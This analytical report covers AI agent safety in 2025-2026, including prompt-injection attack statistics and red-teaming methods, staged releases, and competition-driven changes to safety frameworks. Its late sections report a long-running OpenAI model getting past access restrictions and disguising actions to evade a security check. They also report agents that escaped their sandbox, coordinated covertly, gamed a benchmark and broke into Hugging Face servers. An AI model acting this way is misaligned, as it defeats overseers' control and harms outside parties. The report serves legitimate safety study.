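The same study measured how much the attacker's effort matters. Injections copied exactly as found worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When software revised each injection after every failure, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and 95.41% against the weakest of the seven models. Chen and colleagues tested the models in a sandbox, without the monitors that companies add to their products. Still, a product that resists today's careless attackers could fail against patient ones, who will have more reason to try as the number of users grows.

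A successful test attack would also not necessarily have hurt anyone. Some attacks only changed the agent's answer, while others made it do something, such as alter a file or send a message. Among the adapted attacks on Sonnet 5, 40.57% of those targeting its answers succeeded, compared with only 7.90% of those that required an action. An attack causes real harm only if the agent also has access to something worth taking and the user fails to stop it. Estimating harm would require knowing how often each of these conditions is met, but developers have mostly published only the success rate in tests.

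### OpenAI's cycle for Atlas

OpenAI tried to find attacks before criminals did. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle that begins with an attacker built from a language model. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to find text that would mislead the browser agent. The attacker can test an attack on a simulation of the agent, then use a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the attack before producing a final version. Outsiders can't see that record, so OpenAI's attacker should learn faster than theirs.

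When the attacker finds a new class of weakness, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore attacks of that kind. Staff also study the records for ways to improve monitoring, safety instructions and other protections around the model. OpenAI then sends the update to all users, watches for attacks in real use and uses them in the next round.

In December 2025 the cycle produced an update against attacks that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had revealed. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. After the update, the agent detected the attempt and asked the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't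 compare its progress with Anthropic's.

The update is some evidence against the claim that real use reveals what laboratory tests miss, because a laboratory test found the weakness. The release still helped by attracting outside researchers, who demonstrated their own attacks soon after the launch, and by giving OpenAI real attacks to watch for.

### An admission, and what researchers made of it

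OpenAI conceded that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, had already called it an "unsolved security problem" the day after Atlas came out. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed Stuckey's candour and the plan to detect attack campaigns across all users and block them quickly.

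Willison was less impressed by protections that only make attacks less likely to succeed. In application security, he wrote, "99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the rate in Anthropic's November figures, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. Attempts on the same target are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Willison also thought it unfair to expect users to decide when a logged-in agent was safe. When he tried Atlas on GitHub and on a banking site, the supervision feature did not start, and the agent carried on after he switched to another program.

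Two researchers quoted by Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, doubted that more testing could fix the underlying fault. George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought automated attackers would catch obvious failures but that agents needed much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow. Until they had those limits, he thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, wrote after reading about another attack on Comet that AIs "are not ready to be personal assistants".

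The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison with scams because people can learn to recognise a scam, whereas a language model's difficulty in telling its user's instructions from an attacker's is a technical fault that the developer has to fix. The objection is fair about who is responsible, but the comparison is still reasonable as a forecast, because a company can keep fraud losses tolerable without ending fraud if it limits what a successful fraudster can take.

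### Staged release working, or products widened too soon?

Claude for Chrome is the best evidence that companies stage releases out of caution. Anthropic published a bad result, kept the first group of users small, improved the safeguards and measured them again before admitting more people. It did this after two rivals had opened their agents to everyone on certain subscription plans, when holding back carried a commercial risk. OpenAI's small preview of Operator is weaker evidence because Operator had fewer direct competitors.

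The case has two gaps. First, Anthropic's percentages come from staged attacks, and it has not published how often attacks succeeded against the pilot's users. It lists real-world monitoring as one source of its attack library, alongside automated attackers and outside testers, but does not say how much each contributed. Second, Anthropic never said what rate would be low enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether 1.4% met a standard or was just the rate it had reached when it wanted to expand.

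Comet fits the critical reading better, because Perplexity said it was going slowly due to system load and demand, and users did not get permission requests until after the free release. The limited release did give Brave time to find a serious flaw before most people could install the browser, which is what a small first stage should achieve.

OpenAI's agents fall between the two. OpenAI released them to several paid plans at once but restricted what they could do, then relaxed some of those restrictions. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a February 2026 update made the Atlas agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as working through hundreds of emails. Longer tasks are more useful, but each extra email could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI closed Atlas on August 9, 2026. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says that the successor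 builds on the lessons of Atlas and supports file downloads, which were unavailable to the Atlas agent at launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) linked the closure to competition, reporting that OpenAI was cutting side projects to chase Anthropic.

Because there may never be a complete defence against prompt injection, it is more practical to demand that developers limit an agent's access to what its users could tolerate losing in a successful attack. By that standard, an agent that shopped with approval and had no access to email was defensible in 2025, but one that was logged in to everything and acted without approval was not.

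### Resistance to prompt injection in late 2026

By autumn 2026, attacks that people had written in advance rarely worked on the best models. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, such attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). The researchers then had a group of AI agents search for new attacks and share what they learned, and the agents found attacks that worked. The researchers had turned off the defences Google places around Gemini, so the result applies to the models, not to Google's finished products.

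Models are also weaker against injections that steer an agent to a wrong result close to what the user wanted. These would include an injection from the rice seller who wants a shopping agent to pick its brand. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares them with ordinary injections, which try to make an agent do something unrelated.

| Model | Ordinary attack, one try | Subtler attack, one try | Subtler attack, three tries |
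|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |

A more capable model can be less safe. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of mostly older models, attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs but the smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. Models also obey injections that they can recognise as attacks. Chen and colleagues found that in about three-quarters of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when they asked it separately. Blocking every page that a model flags would block many harmless pages too. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models at this task, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven.

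Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to make the model impossible to fool. Iqbal's *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) assumes that an attacker can mislead the model about anything, and limits what a misled model can do. The system shows the model one part of a web page at a time, so an advertisement's text cannot influence a decision about the checkout button. Separate software allows only the actions that each part supports, and requires the user's consent before acting on third-party content. On 1,091 real pages with added attacks, 73.1% of the attacks got past the planning stage of a conventional agent, compared with 12.8% for the new system. Those 12.8% could at most trigger a consent request. The restrictions disrupted 3.7% of tasks. The design assumes that the website's owner is honest, and relies on the user to read each request before agreeing to it.

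## 2025 to early 2026: what competition did to testing time and safety policies

Observers said that two rival launches in 2025 made OpenAI move faster and a third made it postpone agents. OpenAI also began spending less time testing its models before release. By early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had added provisions about competitors to their safety policies. These policies are better evidence of competition's effects than the release dates are, because the companies gave their reasons in writing.

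### DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and it cost far less to use. Anyone could download its weights. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store. Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive, that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor, and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

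Altman's own statement is better evidence than the closeness of the dates, but he did not name the releases, and most of what followed was already planned. OpenAI released Operator three days after R1, but had planned since November to release it in January. The reasoning model o3-mini followed on January 31, but Altman had said on January 17 that it was a couple of weeks away.

OpenAI is more likely to have brought forward the launch of Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes a report. It released the agent to Pro subscribers on February 2 but published the system card only on February 25, when it opened the agent to Plus subscribers. An early launch would explain the gap, but OpenAI may just have been slow to finish the document, and it said it had completed its safety tests before the first launch. Altman also had a reason to sound quick, because investors that week doubted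 the American companies' lead. His remark is good evidence that he wanted to speed up, but it does little to show that any agent got less testing.

### Manus in March 2025

Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in China, released an invitation-only agent called Manus on March 6, 2025. Manus used a browser and a terminal on a remote computer to do jobs such as sorting CVs and comparing flats. Five days later, OpenAI released a set of tools for building agents, and Reuters reported the news in the context of Chinese startups' progress.

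The only link between the launch of Manus and OpenAI's announcement is their dates. Manus could at most have changed the day of the announcement. There is no sign that it led OpenAI to relax its rules, since OpenAI gave the riskiest tool, the model behind Operator, only to selected developers.

Staged release has another weakness when a developer holds back its own agent but sells the model through an API. A customer can then release a similar agent first, with whatever safeguards the customer chooses. Butterfly Effect, which had not trained a leading model of its own, built Manus on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen when Anthropic did not yet offer consumers a browser agent.

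### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported. He wanted them to focus on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. He delayed work on advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

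This is the best-supported of the three cases, because the reported memo contained a decision about named products and came two weeks after the rival's launch. The details are less certain. AI CERTs' *OpenAI's Product Roadmap Shift*, a blog post from a company that sells professional certificates, describes the hold on agents as indefinite and adds, without giving a source, that OpenAI's leaders also feared data leaks through prompt injection. At least part of the hold was short, since OpenAI announced advertising tests in January 2026.

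Competition can therefore delay an agent as well as hurry it. OpenAI had a limited number of engineers, and Gemini 3 threatened the chatbot that brought in most of its users. But such a delay does little for safety unless somebody uses the time to test, and an agent whose team has moved to other work may get no extra testing. OpenAI still released a new version of its main model, GPT-5.2, on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, told reporters that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the date.

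### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the tests and linked the change to competitive pressure. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released the week after the report. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

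OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions the reports of shorter reviews and notes that OpenAI published new safety rules shortly afterwards.

A rough calculation shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose testers need two months on average to find a dangerous capability, and are equally likely to find it on any given day. Six months of testing would then find it about 95% of the time, and one week about 11%. If automation made each day of testing ten times as productive, a week would find it about 69% of the time. To match the old six months, automation would have to speed up the work about 26-fold. It may well do so for tests OpenAI already knows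 how to run, since software can repeat them thousands of times overnight. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought of, which a tester might come across by chance in the second month.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made faster testing official. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations". Slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders, follow only if the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, asks for them. OpenAI said its tests had to keep up because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training. This is consistent with the Financial Times's reporting, because although reasoning methods made frequent releases possible, a company without close rivals could have used them and still tested each model for months.

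Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that shorter development cycles can turn a review into a procedure that no longer influences decisions. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and reports. All four face strong competition, so the comparison can't show how they would behave without it. The Financial Times also didn't have a count of hours or tests. The reports make it credible that the calendar time for testing was cut by a large amount, but they don't show how many more dangerous faults now get through.

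### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

The same framework allows OpenAI to adjust the level of safeguards it requires of itself in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and one with Critical capability opens a new route.

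To use the clause, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. It must also judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports the comparison. Having to confirm the facts should at least prevent OpenAI from using the clause in the first days after a rival's launch, when the pressure to respond is greatest.

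OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Everyday agent failures fall far below that threshold, so OpenAI can respond to a rival's shopping agent without invoking the clause.

OpenAI's defence is that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everybody and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If a rival sells an agent that finds and exploits software flaws for anyone who pays, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, while OpenAI's strict vetting still inconveniences security teams that want to repair the flaws. The argument is reasonable if the rival's agent is as capable as OpenAI's and as easy to obtain. If it is weaker, or sold only in one country, loosening OpenAI's safeguards would give criminals capabilities they could not already get. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*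 (2025) presents the conditions for loosening safeguards as a guarantee that its own would remain the more protective ones.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The obvious worry is that every company will adopt such a clause and cite the others to justify loosening its own rules. If everyone could measure safeguards on one scale, the last condition would prevent two companies from repeatedly loosening their rules in response to each other, because only the more careful one could loosen its rules, and it would have to remain more careful than the other. It could still drop almost to the other company's level, however low that was.

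Safeguards have many parts, which makes it easier for companies to cite each other's weaknesses as reasons to relax their own protections. For example, company A's filters might block 95% of dangerous requests but anyone can open an account, while company B's filters block only 80% but B checks who each user is. Each can honestly consider itself the more protective. A can then cite B's filters and let its own slip to 90%, while B cites A's open accounts and drops some of its checks. Both are now less safe, and each can repeat the argument. The condition on overall risk should stop them, but it only rules out adjustments that "meaningfully" increase that risk. A company might consider a 2% increase negligible, yet ten such adjustments would raise the total risk by about 22%.

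Competition could also affect OpenAI's safeguards through a route with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate without a formal adjustment, which OpenAI would have to announce. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

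The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* goes further, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. On this view, the rival clause is an exception to a rule that was already loose. The post also praises the new version's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company.

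The framework may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time.

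### What Anthropic stopped promising to do alone

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a promise that applied regardless of what others did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that promise on February 24, 2026.

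The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's plan includes at least maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations for the industry are stricter. Under them, for example, a developer of the most capable models should have a strong argument that even a group backed by a leading state could not use or steal those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

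Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic changed its rule in anticipation of this situation, which it said had not yet arisen.

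Anthropic also had reasons to revise its policy that could apply to a company with no close rivals. It found its capability thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. By the time slower laboratory studies ended, stronger models were available. Governments had also moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the protections it would need later. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

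Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gives competition more weight. It quotes an executive who told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

The policy still contains some promises about competitors. Most apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

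| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors at or near this level have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
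| A competitor at or near this level has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation where the pressure to cut corners is strongest. The second commitment requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic can still pause, and wrote that it would strongly consider doing so, but rivals and customers can't rely on that as they could on a promise. In the two-firm example, a credible promise to test could sometimes keep both firms testing, but a promise that lapses when a rival turns careless is less likely to do so.

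The case for the revision is that a promise the company would break is worth little, and that it is better to admit this before the promise is tested. Anthropic also set conditions on using the argument from competition. If it decides to go ahead largely because others' models pose the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees elect most of the board, must explicitly approve the risk report. The report must then compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and seek regulation. OpenAI's clause requires no such formal vote by people outside management, though a board committee oversees the company's decisions. OpenAI does promise to stay more protective than the rival it cites, while Anthropic makes no such promise about careless rivals.

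Google DeepMind had made part of its policy conditional a year earlier. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described certain safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them. It added that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This condition is closer to Anthropic's later position than to OpenAI's clause, because it can apply even if no one has made a careless release. If each company waits for the others, all three can follow their policies without any of them adopting the safeguard.

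Companies can also adopt safety policies like their competitors'. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that its policy led its own staff to build better filters against weapons requests. It began using those safeguards in May 2025, alone and at what it considered a reasonable cost. Competition does not seem to have prevented companies from adopting safeguards unilaterally when they were affordable, and the conditional clauses concern the expensive ones.

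### How many agent developers publish safety results

These policies come from three of the largest developers, and many agents come from companies that publish much less. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index examined 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. It found published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

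The index counts what companies disclose, so readers can't use it to distinguish an untested agent from one whose developer keeps the results private. It also doesn't measure the effect of competition. But the lack of disclosure it records limits what the rival clauses can achieve. OpenAI has to confirm that another company lacks comparable safeguards, and Anthropic needs strong evidence that all its close competitors have good ones. When most developers publish nothing, a company can rarely establish either and will have to rely on its own judgement of its rivals.

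### What 272 experts believe about competition

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems.

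The experts expected competition to be among the most harmful of the 24 risks over the next five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. Its average severity rating was 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the same as for AI with dangerous capabilities. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, that chance fell to between 5% and 10%, while the chance for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%. The experts apparently think rules or agreements could considerably reduce the risk from racing.

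Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies. The interval around the 16.6%, from 12.0% to 21.6%, describes uncertainty in the panel's average rather than the likelihood of the catastrophe. The definition also assumes the link in dispute, because it describes a race that makes unsafe releases more likely. An expert could rate that danger highly without knowing whether DeepSeek or Gemini 3 shortened any tests. To measure the effect, researchers would need testing times, known faults and planned release dates for many launches, with and without a rival close behind, and developers have not published these data.

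## April to September 2026: the most capable agents go to selected users first

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone if its safeguards fell behind. That month, it had its first models of a class it named Mythos, which it kept from the general public until June because they were so good at breaking into software. Over the summer, OpenAI restricted its own strongest models in similar ways. These restrictions controlled what outsiders could do with a model, but in July, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems.

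### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

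Anthropic chose restricted access, giving the model only to users it had vetted. The first were eleven launch partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It expected other developers, possibly including some who would be careless, to reach the same capabilities soon, and hoped the selected organisations would fix their software before then.

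Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone. It planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model first, then use what it learned to make Mythos-class models safe for general use. On June 2 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. By then the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow part had become checking each flaw, reporting it and getting a repair installed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that the company had "yet to develop".

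A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to the vetted group on the same day. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The two June announcements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic later said that its staff, outside firms and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so some version of those safeguards existed on June 2. The company may have meant that it had not finished testing them. It may also have meant that they were not yet precise enough, because it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable's blocked a good deal of harmless work.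 Anthropic had not said what result would be good enough, and a reader of the June 2 post could not have guessed that the release was a week away.

Fable 5 had been public for three days when, on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own staff. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the demonstration of this bypass had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not reliably check everyone's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The government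 lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 immediately because it hosts the model, but the government forced the withdrawal over Anthropic's objections.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later named the four-month wait as one of nine safety decisions that had cost the company commercially. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was answering a critic and had reason to make the sacrifice sound large. But the wait must have cost something, given how quickly frontier models lose their share of revenue on OpenRouter.

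It is less clear how much time defenders gained. Nine weeks passed between the April announcement and Fable 5, and some partners had started several weeks earlier. Landolt and colleagues, whose model used Mythos Preview's test results, found that a head start of 12 or 24 weeks was best. However, Fable 5 does not give attackers the abilities of Mythos as long as its safeguards hold, so the head start lasted until somebody else offered similar abilities. In June OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits, though it too came with safeguards. In October, six months after the April announcement, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploits. That was sooner than Anthropic had forecast in June, when it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

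OpenAI first responded to Mythos by adopting the same restriction. On April 30 it announced that GPT-5.5 Cyber, a tool for finding and exploiting flaws, would go only to "critical cyber defenders", who had to submit their credentials and describe what they wanted it for. AI Law Wiki (2026) points out that Altman had criticised Anthropic for the same approach. This suggests that companies can follow a rival's caution as well as its haste, although OpenAI and Anthropic may both have been reacting to the same danger.

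### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

Two weeks after the order against Fable, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. The government asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI agreed and shared the participants' names with the government, it said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26. The group included around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Information reported that Altman told staff the limited release was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people who defend computer systems.

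The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, after a 13-day preview. A source told Axios that the administration had given the release a green light. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. A June 2 executive order does bar mandatory licensing of AI models, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight, which must have made the request hard to refuse.

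OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. A preview for twenty approved organisations can help a great deal with the second question, but it is a poor test of the safeguards because vetted users are unlikely to attempt misuse. To test for misuse, OpenAI relied on hired testers and on automated attacks, which took more than 700,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

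The government's intervention also changed the competition for a few weeks. Fable 5 was unavailable when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, but OpenAI could not use its absence to win over the public with the new model. If an outside authority holds every developer to the same standard, none of them gains by skipping tests, as with the liability rule in the invented example of two firms. In June, however, the government dealt with each company separately and had no published standard, so each could still worry that the other would release its model first.

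### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had meanwhile been using a general-purpose model that the company had not released at all. It was designed to work alone for very long periods, and in May OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, described what had gone wrong when a limited group used the model under monitoring.

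Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. Participants in the public benchmark it was working on were asked to post their results on the website GitHub, and the model worked for an hour to get past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results there instead. In another case, it looked for other systems' private answers to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and openly told the user that it was avoiding the check.

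OpenAI's tests, which suited models that work for shorter periods, had not predicted this behaviour. Many safety controls also checked only one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved.

The company paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions, because its models got worse at this as a task went on. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user, and it made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

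OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model connected without a good reason to other machines assigned to the same user, and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account, and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

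OpenAI counts this as support for iterative deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and a small, monitored start let it find the gaps before more people had access. The case fits two of the argument's premises unusually well, because real use revealed failures that tests had missed and OpenAI applied the lessons before the next step. Outsiders could not see either of these happen in the Operator preview.

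But everyone who used the model worked for OpenAI, so the case supports starting with a small group, not with the public. Opponents of early public releases could cite it too, since it shows how much a developer can learn before any customer has the model. OpenAI also left out the numbers needed to judge how well the repair worked, such as how many sessions went wrong and what share of the bad actions the new monitor caught.

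The leak also had consequences outside OpenAI. The company quickly closed the post on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In this case the leak only helped other people with their research, but pausing the model could not retract what it had already published.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

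On the same day OpenAI published this account, its investigators linked its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack from beginning to end, but the company did not know whose agents they were.

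The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents that were stuck, mostly on these tasks, started looking for help elsewhere. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between July 7 and July 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

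OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the attack had not improved the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers improperly, but they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It found no tampering with its publicly downloadable models. The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, and into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

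A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of this activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had become public on July 9, accounted for roughly 5% of it. Both models were running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
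| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue |
| July 4 to 8 | The agents' activity brought down a shared service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | The agents set up a new message board |
| July 10 to 13 | They broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 to 21 | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, traced it and announced its involvement |

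OpenAI had stopped work on the long-running model until it understood the failure, but this time it repaired the service and started again. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know what the other team had seen in May, so about six weeks passed between the first clear warning and the damage to an outside company. OpenAI now says it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. The agents' training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models that completed tasks by exploiting the software around them.

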